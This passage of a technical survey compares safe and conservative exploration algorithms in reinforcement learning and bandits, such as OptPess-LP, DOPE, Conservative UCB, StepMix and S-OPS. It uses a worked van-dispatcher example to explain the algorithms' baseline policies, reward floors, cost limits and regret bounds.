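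A blend has an advantage over a coin toss because the blended action is itself safe. In a drug trial, every patient would get a mixture close to the established treatment, and nobody would get the untested one at full strength. But this relies on the effects being linear. Two drugs that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, so even a small dose of the second might do damage that the formula doesn't predict. Some actions can't be averaged at all, such as a single van's choice between two routes.

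### Waiting until the baseline passes

Liu and colleagues' algorithm, OptPess-LP, chooses only policies expected to be safe on their own. Before each episode, it computes the baseline's pessimistic cost from the data, as it would for any other policy. If that cost is at or above the midpoint between c and τ (0.275 for the dispatcher), it runs the baseline. Otherwise, it runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most τ.

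If the confidence bounds hold, a policy's true cost can't exceed its pessimistic cost, so every policy whose pessimistic cost is within the limit is safe. Unlike S-OPS, OptPess-LP never deliberately runs a policy that might break the constraint.

The midpoint leaves room to try policies close to the baseline. Suppose the dispatcher's baseline were the previous dispatcher's habit of driving C and D on nine days in ten and B on the tenth, with a known cost of 0.11. The midpoint would then be 0.205. When the baseline's pessimistic cost falls to 0.205, the dispatcher still has no data on A, so A's pessimistic cost is 1. A policy that drives A half the time has a pessimistic cost of about 0.60, which is too high. A policy that drives A on 10% of days and otherwise follows the baseline has a pessimistic cost of about 0.28, which is low enough. The dispatcher can drive A on at most about 12% of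 days. Small departures from the baseline become available first because they rarely use the unknown route. Each trip on A then narrows the bounds, and the permitted share grows.

Pessimism about cost can prevent optimism about reward from leading the learner to the best policy, because that policy may fail the pessimistic cost check. Suppose the dispatcher knows B well (reward 0.50, cost 0.20) but has no data on A. With A's pessimistic cost at 1, a mix of A and B can use A at most 12.5% of the time. Even if the dispatcher optimistically gives A the highest possible reward of 1, this mix appears to earn only 0.5625. Now add a fifth route that the dispatcher knows will earn 0.58 at a cost of exactly 0.30. The dispatcher would choose that route every day and never learn enough about A to discover that the best mix of A and B earns 0.60.

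For the permitted mix to look as good as 0.60, the dispatcher would have to credit A with a reward of 1.30, which is more than any route can earn. Liu and colleagues deliberately allow such inflated estimates. They add a bonus to each estimated reward, equal to the width of its confidence bound times this factor:

1 + |S|H + 4H(1 + |S|H)/(τ − c)

|S| is the number of states. For the dispatcher's uniform baseline, with |S| = H = 1 and τ − c = 0.05, the first two terms come to 2 and the last to 160. The bonus is 81 times what ordinary optimism would require, mostly because the margin is so small. S-OPS doesn't need this correction, since the best permitted policy always qualifies as a candidate.

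The wait can also be very long. Under uniform choice, the dispatcher's pessimistic estimate of the baseline is about 0.25 + b(N), where N is the number of trips on each route. This estimate falls below 0.275 once b(N) is below 0.025. With bounds that hold over 100,000 days, that takes about 13,000 trips on each route, or 53,000 days in total. This is 145 years for a dispatcher with one van, or about a year for a company that sends out 150 vans a day. The bounds in Liu and colleagues' paper are even wider.

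Much of this wait is unnecessary for safety. By about day 3,300, the pessimistic cost of driving B every day would be down to 0.30. After that, mixes of B with a little A would also pass, and they earn more than the baseline. The safety proof covers any policy whose pessimistic cost is at most τ, but OptPess-LP doesn't search for these policies until the baseline has passed its own test. OptPess-LP is also given an upper bound of 0.25 on the baseline's cost at the start, but it still has to establish this bound from data. S-OPS uses the known bound directly in its formula, so it can start on the first day.

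Bura and colleagues found that their implementation of OptPess-LP ran the baseline for long stretches. Their own algorithm, DOPE, also runs only the baseline at first. It then chooses a policy together with the most favourable transition probabilities that the data allow, which encourages exploration. A pessimistic penalty on uncertain costs and transitions keeps the policy safe. In their simulations, DOPE explored more effectively than OptPess-LP.

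### The baseline is still an assumption

None of these algorithms finds its first safe policy by itself. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends the combination of optimistic rewards and pessimistic costs to tasks with several competing goals. Its main algorithms still assume a known policy that satisfies every constraint with a margin. Zuo and Stradi make the same assumption.

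Li and colleagues argue that a safe baseline policy is often available in practice, and give the example of a cautious rule-based controller for a self-driving car. They also show that the learner doesn't need to know the policy's exact costs, because it can estimate them conservatively while running the policy. If the learner doesn't know a safe policy, they no longer promise zero constraint violation.

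## What if the rule is to do no worse than current practice?

The dispatcher's limit of 0.30 was set externally, and the baseline was useful because it happened to respect that limit. Many organisations have no such limit, but they do have a current practice that works tolerably well and a manager who will end the experiment if results fall much below it. The constraint is then a reward floor, which requires the learner to earn at least a set fraction of the baseline's reward.

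The baseline satisfies a reward floor by definition, so the firm doesn't need years of records or a fact about road crews to show that the baseline is safe. But a reward floor doesn't limit harm that the reward leaves out. Route A earns 0.90, so a dispatcher constrained only by a reward floor will end up driving A every day and damaging 60% of loads. A firm that wants to avoid this needs the cost limit as well, or a reward that already counts the damage. The examples below omit the cost limit, so the best policy in them is to drive A every day. Choosing uniformly among the routes earns 0.40 a day less.

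### Saving up for experiments

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, introduce the problem through an invented company whose manager wants to try new versions of its website. The company needs cash and can't afford to be more than 10% behind its usual revenue at any moment, including the first week. Write r₀ for the baseline's expected reward in an episode and α for the fraction that the company is prepared to lose. The floor applies to the running total after every episode t:

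R(π₁) + … + R(πₜ) ≥ (1 − α) t r₀

The budget Z is the amount by which the total exceeds the floor:

Zₜ = R(π₁) + … + R(πₜ) − (1 − α) t r₀

For the dispatcher, r₀ is 0.50. If α is 0.1, the floor rises by 0.45 a day. A day on the baseline earns 0.50 and adds 0.05 to the budget. A day on an untried route might earn nothing, which would reduce the budget by 0.45. Nine baseline days therefore build up enough budget for one trial. If the trial on day 10 earns nothing, the total is 4.50, which is exactly 90% of the 5.00 that the baseline would have earned.

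The algorithm, Conservative UCB (upper confidence bound), first picks the option with the highest optimistic reward, as an ordinary exploration algorithm would. It then calculates what the budget would be if every trip so far and the one it is considering earned only the lowest reward consistent with the data. If that budget is zero or more, it makes the trip. Otherwise it runs the baseline.

The algorithm repeats this calculation every day with its latest estimates, so the value it credits to old trips can rise. Suppose the dispatcher has made 16 trips on A, with an average reward of 0.90. Using the last section's confidence bounds for 1,000 days, A's reward is at least 0.29. The dispatcher first counted the early trips as worth nothing in the budget, but can now count all 16 at 0.29 each. The total of 4.6 is enough for ten more trials of untested routes. After about 30 trips, A's guaranteed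 reward passes 0.45, and the dispatcher can drive A without drawing on savings.

Like the cost limit, the floor applies only to expected values, so a company could meet it and still take in less than 90% of its usual cash in a poor month.

### The price of the floor

With K alternatives to the baseline and L for a factor that grows only logarithmically with T, Wu and colleagues prove that the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of order

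√(TKL) + KL/(αr₀)

The first term is the loss from exploring without a floor. The second is the extra loss from imposing the floor, and it is added to the first instead of multiplying it. The paper compares this with a simpler plan: run the baseline until the savings could cover the worst losses of an ordinary algorithm, then switch to that algorithm. For the dispatcher over 10,000 days, ignoring constants and logarithms, the ordinary algorithm could lose 200, which would take 4,000 days to save at 0.05 a day. The second term of the bound for Conservative UCB is only 80.

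No algorithm can avoid a penalty of this form. Wu and colleagues show that if an algorithm meets the floor whatever the alternatives earn, then for some set of average rewards its expected regret is at least the larger of

K/(51.5 αr₀) and √(KT)/7.2

as long as T is large enough and r₀ isn't too close to 0 or 1. For the dispatcher over 10,000 days, these come to 1.6 and 28, so the floor's contribution to the bound is negligible at α = 0.1. It becomes the larger of the two only when α falls below about 0.006. The lower bound is therefore evidence about how the loss must grow as the floor tightens, and says little about its size for a typical firm.

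The lower bound also holds when the algorithm has to meet the floor only at the end of the run. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, however, an algorithm with this looser requirement had much lower regret than one that had to meet the floor every round. It explored early and was below the floor in the early rounds.

If rewards can change arbitrarily from day to day, the second term grows with 1/(αr₀)², which is 400 for the dispatcher instead of 20. Wu and colleagues leave open whether this increase is inherent to the problem or comes from a weakness in their algorithm or proof.

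### Options that resemble each other

Testing options one at a time is slow when there are hundreds of them. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) studies options that share features, such as advertisements described by their topic and length. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the learner doesn't know the weights. Showing one advertisement therefore helps the learner estimate the rewards of similar ones. The set of options can change from one visitor to the next, and so can the baseline's choice.

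The CLUCB algorithm keeps track of every set of weights consistent with the data. It picks the option that looks best under the most favourable weights, then checks whether the floor would still be met under the least favourable ones. If the check fails, it follows the baseline.

Kazerouni and colleagues prove that CLUCB uses the baseline only a limited number of times, however long it runs. Over m exploratory rounds, the loss that might go undetected because of uncertainty grows roughly like √m, while the loss that the floor permits grows in proportion to m. The permitted loss therefore eventually stays larger, and from then on the learner never needs the baseline. The floor thus adds a fixed amount of loss, whereas in the bound for Conservative UCB the added loss grows slowly through L.

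The fixed amount can be large. The limit on the number of baseline rounds is 114 times the square of the number of features, or 1,824 for four features, before several other factors are applied. In simulations with 100 options, four features and the tenth-best option as the baseline, CLUCB never fell below the floor in the first 1,000 rounds. The same algorithm without the check fell below it in a significant share of rounds, especially when α was small.

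### Why these methods stay on the baseline too long

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) examined both methods in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* and found that the learner often stays on the baseline much longer than the floor requires. When they gave a version of Conservative UCB the true budget instead of a pessimistic estimate, it had almost the same regret as an algorithm with no floor. Most of the extra regret from caution therefore came from the learner's uncertainty about how much reward it had already earned.

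Part of this uncertainty is avoidable. Suppose the dispatcher has made 25 exploratory trips on each of the four routes, and the average rewards match the true ones. Conservative UCB applies a separate pessimistic estimate to each route. That credits A with 0.41 a trip, B with 0.01, and C and D with nothing, for a total of 10.5. But the dispatcher knows that the 100 trips brought in about 50. The only doubt is how much of this was luck, and good and bad luck largely cancel over 100 trips. A confidence bound on the total subtracts 24.5, leaving 25.5. The additional 15 would allow 33 more trials. Garcelon and colleagues use this bound on the total in place of the separate estimates.

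Their other change concerns what the learner does when its first choice fails the test. Conservative UCB goes straight back to the baseline, even if another option would have passed. The new algorithm chooses the most promising option among those that pass. Wu and colleagues had suggested falling back on the option with the highest guaranteed reward, but this helped much less in the simulations, probably because the learner gains little new information from choosing that option.

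Garcelon and colleagues generated 70 random problems with ten options each and reported the one in which their method had the smallest advantage over Conservative UCB. Over a million rounds with α = 0.05, the new way of estimating the budget cut regret by 43% on its own, the new way of choosing options cut it by 12%, and the two together cut it by more than 51%. Only the experiments show this improvement, since the bound proved for the new method is of the same order as the earlier one.

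They also question whether the floor needs to hold every day, since a manager might check the figures only every few weeks. The learner can then explore as long as running the baseline afterwards would bring the total back up to the floor by the next check. If the dispatcher's manager checks every 100 days, the floor at the first check is 45, which 90 baseline days are enough to earn. The dispatcher can therefore make ten untested trips in the first ten days, instead of one every ten days. The worst case at day 100 is the same, but the dispatcher learns the results much earlier. On day 10, however, the firm might have earned nothing and be far below the floor. If checks can come at any time, the learner has to satisfy the floor every day.

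### Budgets when actions have lasting effects

So far, a trial has affected only the day it happened. Suppose instead that an exploratory trip leaves the van at a remote depot, and that choosing routes at random from there earns 0.40 a day. The dispatcher returns to the baseline to rebuild the budget, but each day now adds 0.40 to the total while the floor rises by 0.45. The budget shrinks by 0.05 a day until the van is back where the baseline would have kept it.

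The learner has to compare its total reward with what the baseline would have earned had it been in charge from the start. The learner can't observe that history, which may include states it has never visited, so it has to estimate the baseline's total. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) identifies this as the main difference from bandits.

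Garcelon and colleagues set the floor on the expected reward of the particular sequence of policies that the learner has executed, which must stay above 1 − α times the baseline's expected reward over the same period. A floor on the rewards actually received would be impossible to guarantee, because even the best policy could miss it through bad luck. A floor on each policy's long-run average would ignore the bad start that a policy may have after a switch. Averaging over everything the learner might have done isn't practical, since the learner sees only one run.

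The CUCRL2 algorithm makes a pessimistic estimate for every policy it has run and for the one it wants to run next. For each exploratory policy, it also subtracts an allowance for having started in an unfavourable state. These allowances add up, so in a task that never restarts, the number of steps on the baseline can grow like the square root of the total number of steps. If the task restarts from the same state in each episode, the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically. Ignoring constants, that means about 100 baseline steps in 10,000 steps without restarts, but about 9 baseline episodes in 10,000 episodes with them. The result for tasks without restarts also assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state, so no mistake can leave the learner permanently stuck.

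Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated warehouse that holds up to six items, with a standard restocking rule as the baseline. The rule earned 0.565 a month on average, and the best policy earned 0.603. CUCRL2 stayed at or above the floor throughout the first 15,000 steps in all its settings. The unconstrained algorithm it was built on often fell below the floor in that period but approached the best policy sooner.

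### When savings can't be carried over

A running total lets good episodes cancel bad ones, as a net total of violations does. If each episode is a patient, nine patients may get the usual treatment while the tenth gets a treatment that does no good.

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applies the floor to each episode separately. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the learner runs must have an expected reward of at least a fixed number γ. Under a running total, a dispatcher who has discovered that A earns 0.90 adds 0.45 to the budget with each trip on A, which is enough for a complete trial of another route the next day. Under a floor of 0.45 for each day, the next day's policy must have an expected reward of at least 0.45, however much the dispatcher earned on earlier days.

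A floor for each episode is equivalent to a cost limit. If cost is 1 minus reward, earning at least 0.45 means a cost of at most 0.55. The baseline's cost is 0.50, so its margin d is again 0.05, and the methods of the last section apply. EpsMix, one of Li and colleagues' two algorithms, tosses a coin between whole policies much as S-OPS does. If the dispatcher knew that the baseline earned 0.50 but knew nothing about A, EpsMix would drive A with probability 0.10, because the baseline would still contribute 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45. That is the same rate as one trial after nine baseline days, but the floor now holds every morning. As with S-OPS, it holds only in expectation, before the toss.

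Their other algorithm, StepMix, mixes the policies within an episode. For an episode of H steps, it considers H + 1 candidates, each of which follows the baseline for a different number of steps, from 0 to H, and then switches to the policy with the highest optimistic reward. StepMix picks the earliest-switching candidate whose pessimistic reward is at least γ. It mixes this candidate with the one that switches a step earlier, in the proportion that brings the pessimistic reward down to exactly γ.

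Suppose a trip has three steps and γ is 1.35. The pessimistic rewards might be:

| Steps on the baseline before switching | Pessimistic reward |
|---|---|
| 3 (baseline throughout) | 1.45 |
| 2 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 1.20 |
| 0 (optimistic policy throughout) | 0.80 |

Switching to the optimistic policy after two steps passes, but switching after one step fails. The share of the riskier candidate, switching after one step, is (1.40 − 1.35)/(1.40 − 1.20), or 25%. The driver therefore follows the baseline at the first step, the optimistic policy 25% of the time and the baseline otherwise at the second, and the optimistic policy at the third.

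The last section showed that tossing a coin at every step can combine two safe policies into a dangerous one. StepMix avoids this because the two candidates differ at only one step, so a toss at that step has the same effect as a toss at the start. The learner begins exploring near the end of the episode, where a mistake can affect only the few remaining steps, and moves towards the beginning as its estimates improve.

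Both algorithms are given the baseline policy but not its reward, so they have to run it until its pessimistic reward reaches γ. With the last section's bounds for 100,000 days, that would take the dispatcher about 13,000 days. The algorithms also need γ as a number. A company that asks for "90% of what we make now" without knowing what it makes now would have to estimate the floor too, as Wu et al. and Kazerouni et al. do in the versions of their algorithms for an unknown baseline reward.

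With Δ for the difference between the best policy's expected reward and the baseline's, the regret of both algorithms is at most of order

√(H³|S||A|T) + H³|S||A|Δ/d²

up to logarithms and smaller terms, where |A| is the number of actions. As in the bandit case, the price of the floor is an extra term that doesn't grow with T, apart from logarithms. Li and colleagues compare it with an earlier lower bound for floors on a running total, where the last factor is Δ/(d(d + Δ)) instead of Δ/d². They describe the gap as a small constant. It doesn't depend on T, but for the dispatcher, with Δ = 0.40 and d = 0.05, the two factors are 160 and 18. The gap is a factor of nine, and it would widen if the margin shrank.

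In simulations with five states, five actions and three steps, both algorithms approached the best policy without falling below the floor, and EpsMix was slightly faster. In a second, smaller test, DOPE stopped using the baseline sooner but had much higher regret, and OptPess-LP never stopped using it. Li and colleagues also show that recorded episodes from a safe policy can replace the policy itself. The number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the margin.

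### A baseline that improves

If the floor is tied to old practice, a learner that discovers a much better treatment can still give later patients something nearly as poor as the old one. *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) therefore re-estimates the baseline from all the data before each episode. In the dispatcher's case, once the data show that A earns at least 0.80, driving A becomes the baseline. Choosing uniformly, which used to define the floor, would then fall 0.30 short of the new baseline.

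A per-step version of the rule prevents gains in one part of an episode from offsetting losses in another. It compares each action with what the baseline would do from the same state, counts any expected shortfall, and ignores any gain. The sum of these shortfalls must stay within an exploration budget η in every episode. For example, if one decision lowers a patient's expected reward by 0.05 relative to the baseline and the next raises it by 0.05, the sum is still 0.05.

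A learner could meet this rule by exploring from the start of each episode until half the budget is gone, then following the baseline, but it would never explore situations that arise late in treatment. Xu and colleagues' algorithm instead records the state in which it stopped exploring. In later episodes it follows the baseline until it reaches that state again, then resumes exploring from there. The exploratory segments of several episodes together form one complete exploratory episode.

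The proof needs two strong assumptions. Every policy must be able to reach every state from any other within half an episode on average, and no single action may do more than η/2 worse than any policy the learner might follow. The second seems hard to defend in medicine, where one wrong dose can kill. The safety requirement also adds more to the regret bound than it does for StepMix. Part of the bound is proportional to √T/η, so halving the exploration budget η doubles a term that grows with T.

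Xu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated medical tasks. In the first, built from hospital records in the MIMIC-III dataset, each episode was one patient's treatment for sepsis, and the learner chose doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Over at least four runs, the method's regret levelled off about as quickly as that of an unconstrained algorithm and of Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm for a running total. It kept to the exploration budget most of the time, while the other two broke it much more often. The comparison is a little unfair to the running-total algorithm, which was designed to satisfy a different rule. Keeping to the budget most of the time is also weaker than the theorem's guarantee that, with high probability, no patient's treatment will exceed it.

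The second task was to choose drugs for simulated HIV patients over 1,000 episodes. The states are continuous, so the learner used neural networks and treated nearby states as the same. On average over at least nine runs, it broke the rule far less often than ordinary Q-learning, a standard method that sometimes acts at random. The highest returns, in millions, were 3.84, 3.72 and 3.78 for exploration budgets of 40, 60 and 100, compared with 3.82 for Q-learning and 3.75 for a purely cautious learner. These returns differ little and don't rise steadily with the budget, so they are weak evidence that exploring more found better treatments. There is stronger evidence that the learner could avoid most violations without losing much reward.

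### Spending an opponent's mistakes

A similar budget appears in repeated zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss and the safe baseline is itself a random choice. Against a thief who waits on one of four routes, choosing uniformly limits the risk of robbery to 0.25 a day. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2012), a player can depart from such a strategy to exploit a weak opponent, without risking a worse result overall, by risking only what the opponent's mistakes have already yielded. Suppose the dispatcher learns that the thief spent Monday on a closed road. The risk that day was zero instead of 0.25, so on Tuesday the dispatcher can accept a risk of up to 0.50, for example by putting half the probability on a route that the thief seems to avoid. Even if the thief is waiting there, the expected number of robberies over the two days is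 0.50, which equals the two-day limit under uniform choice. If the van got through on Monday only because the thief picked the wrong one of the four routes, the budget does not grow, because that was luck rather than a mistake by the thief. As long as the thief keeps waiting on one of the four routes, a dispatcher who chooses uniformly never builds up a budget and must keep choosing uniformly.

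## What does the caution cost in regret?

A dispatcher who has to keep the expected cost at or below 0.30 loses reward in two ways. On days when the dispatcher uses the baseline, uniform choice, instead of a better policy, the reward is 0.50 instead of 0.60. The dispatcher also rejects good policies because their cost is still uncertain, and this can continue long after the dispatcher has stopped using the baseline.

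The best permitted policy has a cost of exactly 0.30, which is the limit, so any allowance for error puts its pessimistic cost over the limit. Suppose the dispatcher had followed this policy for 10,000 days, or about 27 years, making 2,500 trips on A and 7,500 on B. The confidence bound b(N) would be about 2.67/√N, and the policy's pessimistic cost would still be about 0.337. Even with that much data, a dispatcher who accepts only policies that pass the pessimistic check, as OptPess-LP does, could take A on only 16% of days instead of 25%, and would lose 0.035 a day, a third of what uniform choice loses.

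The loss would end if the best policy had some slack. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies a stricter rule, under which every action must satisfy the limit by itself. Under this rule, the dispatcher could never drive A, and the best permitted route would be B, whose cost is 0.10 below the limit. After about 700 trips, B's pessimistic cost would normally stay under 0.30, so the dispatcher could drive it every day.

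Amani and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret is of order √T if the best action satisfies the safety constraint with slack and the learner knows how much. With no slack, their bound rises to order T^(2/3). The algorithm begins by choosing at random among actions it already knows are safe. If this lasts n rounds, it adds regret proportional to n, and the remaining estimation error adds regret proportional to 1/√n in each later round. The total, n + T/√n, is smallest when n is of order T^(2/3), which makes the total of order T^(2/3) as well.

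In C-UCRL, Zheng and Ratliff's algorithm, the two kinds of loss differ greatly in size. The algorithm works in rounds of increasing length. In round k, it follows the baseline for h steps, then spends (k − 1)h steps on the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those that pass the pessimistic check. With h = 10, the dispatcher would complete about 44 rounds in 10,000 days. The baseline, uniform choice, would be used on 440 of those days, for a total loss of only 44.

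The number of baseline steps grows like √T, and Zheng and Ratliff's proof relies only on the data from those steps. The errors in the estimates therefore shrink like 1/T^(1/4), and over T steps they add up to a loss of order T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 for the dispatcher. The real loss may be smaller, because the learner also gathers data while it runs other policies. In Zheng and Ratliff's simulation, where the baseline chose uniformly between two actions, the best policy took the more rewarding action 75% of the time, and the learner's average never went above that.

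### Where the factor 1/d comes from

S-OPS, which tosses a coin between the baseline and a candidate, pays for its caution mostly in baseline episodes. How many it needs follows from the mixing rule. When the candidate's pessimistic cost w is above τ, the baseline runs with probability λ = (w − τ)/(w − c), where c is the known bound on the baseline's cost. Since d = τ − c, multiplying out gives

λd = (1 − λ)(w − τ)

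The left side is the slack the baseline contributes on average, and the right side is the excess the candidate might use up. If the candidate policy is to drive A every day and the dispatcher knows nothing about A, both sides are about 0.047 (0.933 × 0.05 on the left and 0.067 × 0.70 on the right).

Write e for the candidate's estimated excess, which is w − τ or zero, whichever is larger. With several constraints, e is the largest excess on any of them, and the equation becomes an inequality, λd ≤ (1 − λ)e. Dividing by d and adding up over all episodes gives

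Σₜ λₜ ≤ (1/d) Σₜ (1 − λₜ) eₜ

The sum on the left is the expected number of baseline episodes. To bound the sum on the right, recall that S-OPS only considers candidates whose optimistic cost is at most τ. The estimated excess therefore can't exceed the distance between the pessimistic and optimistic costs, which is 2b(N) for a single route. The weight 1 − λ is the probability that the candidate runs, so a large excess adds little to the sum if the candidate rarely runs, and each time it does run, the learner gets new data and the distance shrinks.

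Apart from chance variation, the weighted excesses therefore add up to no more than the total uncertainty on the trips the learner actually makes. On the nth trip down a route, that uncertainty is proportional to 1/√n, and 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is a little less than 2√N. The total over T episodes is thus of order √T, and the number of baseline episodes is of order √T/d. Each baseline episode can lose at most H in a task of H steps.

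This argument comes from Zuo and Stradi's preprint of October 2026, which changes the proof for S-OPS but not the algorithm. They report that the original analysis gave a regret of order √T/d² because it added up the excesses without the weights. The candidate is certain to run in at least a fraction d/H of episodes, so dropping the weights can inflate the sum by a factor of H/d, which is 20 for the dispatcher.

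A small margin also makes it harder for S-OPS to learn which policies earn the most. The algorithm estimates the loss from each action by dividing what it observes by roughly the probability of taking that action, so the estimates are noisy when the candidate seldom runs. Zuo and Stradi show that this part of the regret is also of order √T/d, so it doesn't change the overall rate.

### Bounds from 2020 to 2026

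*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced DOPE+, the most recent in the line of algorithms that began with OptPess-LP and DOPE. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for a baseline with a larger margin and then runs S-OPS from that baseline. The table compares the proven bounds. It also includes OptCMDP (Efroni and colleagues, 2020), which needs no baseline but may break the constraint while learning.

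The bounds leave out constants, logarithmic factors, and the numbers of steps, states and actions. They assume d is below 1. The last column gives each formula's value for the dispatcher over 10,000 days, with d = 0.05 and ρ = 0.20.

| Algorithm | Regret | Violation | Main assumptions | Dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP (2020) | √T | √T | No baseline | 100 |
| C-UCRL (2020) | T^(3/4) | Zero | Safe baseline, known transitions, long-run average reward | 1,000 |
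| OptPess-LP (2021) | √T/d + 1/d² | Zero | Baseline with known cost | 2,400 |
| DOPE (2022) | √T/d | Zero | Baseline with known cost | 2,000 |
| DOPE+ (2024) | √T/d + 1/d² | Zero | Baseline with known cost | 2,400 |
| S-OPS, original analysis (2024) | √T/d² | Zero | Baseline with known cost; rewards may change arbitrarily | 40,000 |
| S-OPS, new analysis (October 2026) | √T/d | Zero | Upper bound on baseline's cost; rewards may change arbitrarily | 2,000 |
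| MA-OPS (October 2026, preprint) | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) | Zero | Upper bound on baseline's cost; rewards may change arbitrarily | 600 |

The C-UCRL entry isn't directly comparable with the others because C-UCRL knows the transitions, which makes learning easier. Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy (2024), in *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, list the same bound for C-UCRL and note that it applies only to tasks in which every policy eventually reaches every state. Their own algorithm needs neither a baseline policy nor known transitions. Its regret, averaged over the problems it might face, is of order √T, but its constraint violations can also grow like √T.

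OptCMDP has the same trade-off. With the numbers of steps, states and actions included, DOPE's regret bound is H/d times OptCMDP's, or 20 times larger in the dispatcher's case. In return, DOPE never breaks the rule, whereas a dispatcher using OptCMDP could exceed the limit by a total of order 100 over the 10,000 days.

Bura and colleagues' theorem for DOPE has no 1/d² term, but the algorithm starts with a number of baseline episodes proportional to 1/d². Ignoring constants, that is 400 days for the dispatcher. The loss from these episodes is smaller than √T/d once T exceeds 1/d², so it matters little in long runs.

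Yu and colleagues found a flaw in Bura and colleagues' proof for DOPE. DOPE adds an allowance to each cost because the learner doesn't know the transitions exactly. The proof relies on this allowance never rising, so that once the baseline passes the pessimistic check, it keeps passing. But the allowance can rise when new data change the estimated transition probabilities. Yu and colleagues call the problem minor and provide a slightly larger allowance that never rises.

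DOPE+ lowers the regret bound from order H³ to H^2.5, where H is the number of steps in an episode. DOPE's allowance at every step assumes that a wrong transition could change the cost of the rest of the episode by up to H. But changes that large can't happen at every step of one episode, because the total cost is at most H. By bounding the sum of the variances over the episode, Yu and colleagues cut the main coefficient of the allowance from 2H to 8√H. The new coefficient is smaller only when an episode has more than 16 steps.

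All the algorithms in the table assume few enough states and actions for the learner to keep a separate count for each. According to Zuo and Stradi, Kitamura and colleagues (2025) extended guarantees of this kind to linear function approximation, which describes states and actions by a list of features so that the learner can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones.

### When staying put beats the bound

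If the dispatcher never left uniform choice, the regret after 10,000 days would be exactly 1,000. Most of the regret bounds in the table are larger. Ignoring constants, the new bound for S-OPS, √T/d, is 2,000, so it doesn't rule out S-OPS doing worse than uniform choice. The original bound of 40,000 is more than any policy's regret could be, since even driving C every day would give a regret of only 3,000.

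The bound √T/d falls below the loss from uniform choice only after 40,000 days, or 110 years. If the Slater margin ρ replaces the baseline margin d, the bound √T/ρ is 500 and falls below that loss after 2,500 days. This is an improvement in theory, but it depends on the constants being small.

With the earlier confidence bounds and δ = 0.05, the dispatcher's uncertainties over 10,000 days could add up to about 2,000, rather than √T = 100. Dividing by d gives a limit of 40,000 baseline days, which is longer than the run itself. The calculation would rule out using the baseline every day only in runs longer than about 220,000 days. A company with 150 vans would accumulate that many van-days in four years.

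The gap between theory and practice widens in larger tasks. One of Bura and colleagues' simulations is a media player that receives video through a fast or a slow connection. The learner tries to keep the player's buffer from running empty while using the fast connection for at most 5 of the 10 steps in an episode on average. The baseline uses it once, so d is 4. The task has 21 states and two actions. Still leaving out constants and logarithms, DOPE's bound falls below the largest possible regret, 10 per episode, only after about 550,000 episodes, and OptPess-LP's only after about 76 million.

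In the simulation, DOPE's regret grew linearly at first and then slowed to roughly square-root growth. At that point, OptPess-LP hadn't yet explored enough for its regret growth to slow. The bounds therefore rank the two algorithms correctly, but they are too loose to predict either one's regret.

A constant from a proof can prevent an algorithm from working at all. In DOPE+, the allowance for unknown transitions includes a term with a factor of 10,000. On a small task with 5 states, 5 actions and 20 steps per episode, the allowance would still be above 50,000 per step after a million episodes, although no step can cost more than 1. No policy, not even the baseline, could pass the pessimistic check in that time. Using DOPE+ on such a task would require smaller constants, which the proof does not cover.

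The bounds are still useful. They show how the loss grows as runs get longer or margins get smaller, and one bound led Zuo and Stradi to ask whether a learner with a small margin could find a larger one. But a manager deciding whether to let the dispatcher experiment for 10,000 days would learn more from a simulation.

### What no safe algorithm can avoid

Some of the loss is inherent in the problem. Zuo and Stradi prove a lower bound of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), which matches the bound for MA-OPS except for logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the numbers of steps, states and actions. The proof uses two constructions, one for each term. Both have one-step episodes, three actions and a threshold of 0.50. The figures below are for d = 0.02, ρ = 0.10 and 10,000 episodes.

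The term √T/ρ comes from a rewarding action that may sit just above the threshold:

| Action | Reward | Cost, version 1 | Cost, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Rewarding action | 1 | 0.50125 | 0.50 |
| Low-cost action | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In version 2, the best policy is to take the rewarding action every time. In version 1, that would break the rule, so a safe learner has to put at least 1.2% of its probability on the other two actions. Telling the versions apart would take on the order of 1/0.00125², or 640,000, trials, and the learner has only 10,000. It therefore has to keep taking the other actions some of the time even in version 2, where the rule doesn't require it. It loses 0.5 each time it takes one of them, which adds up to about 62 over the whole run.

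The excess of 0.00125 is 1/(8√T). The learner could detect a much larger excess, and a smaller one would need less dilution. The dilution needed is about the excess divided by ρ, so the loss over T episodes is proportional to √T/ρ.

The term 1/(dρ) comes from two actions whose costs may be swapped:

| Action | Reward | Cost, version 1 | Cost, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
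| X | 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Y | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

One of X and Y is safe and as rewarding as possible, but the learner doesn't know which. A policy that satisfies the constraint in both versions can put a total probability of at most 2d/(ρ + 2d) on X and Y, which is 29% here. The learner needs a number of trials proportional to 1/ρ² to tell the versions apart, and it can make only about 2d/ρ trials per episode. It therefore needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/(dρ), and it loses at least two-thirds of a unit in each. If d were 0.002, a safe policy could use X and Y only 4% of the time, and the learner would need several times as many episodes.

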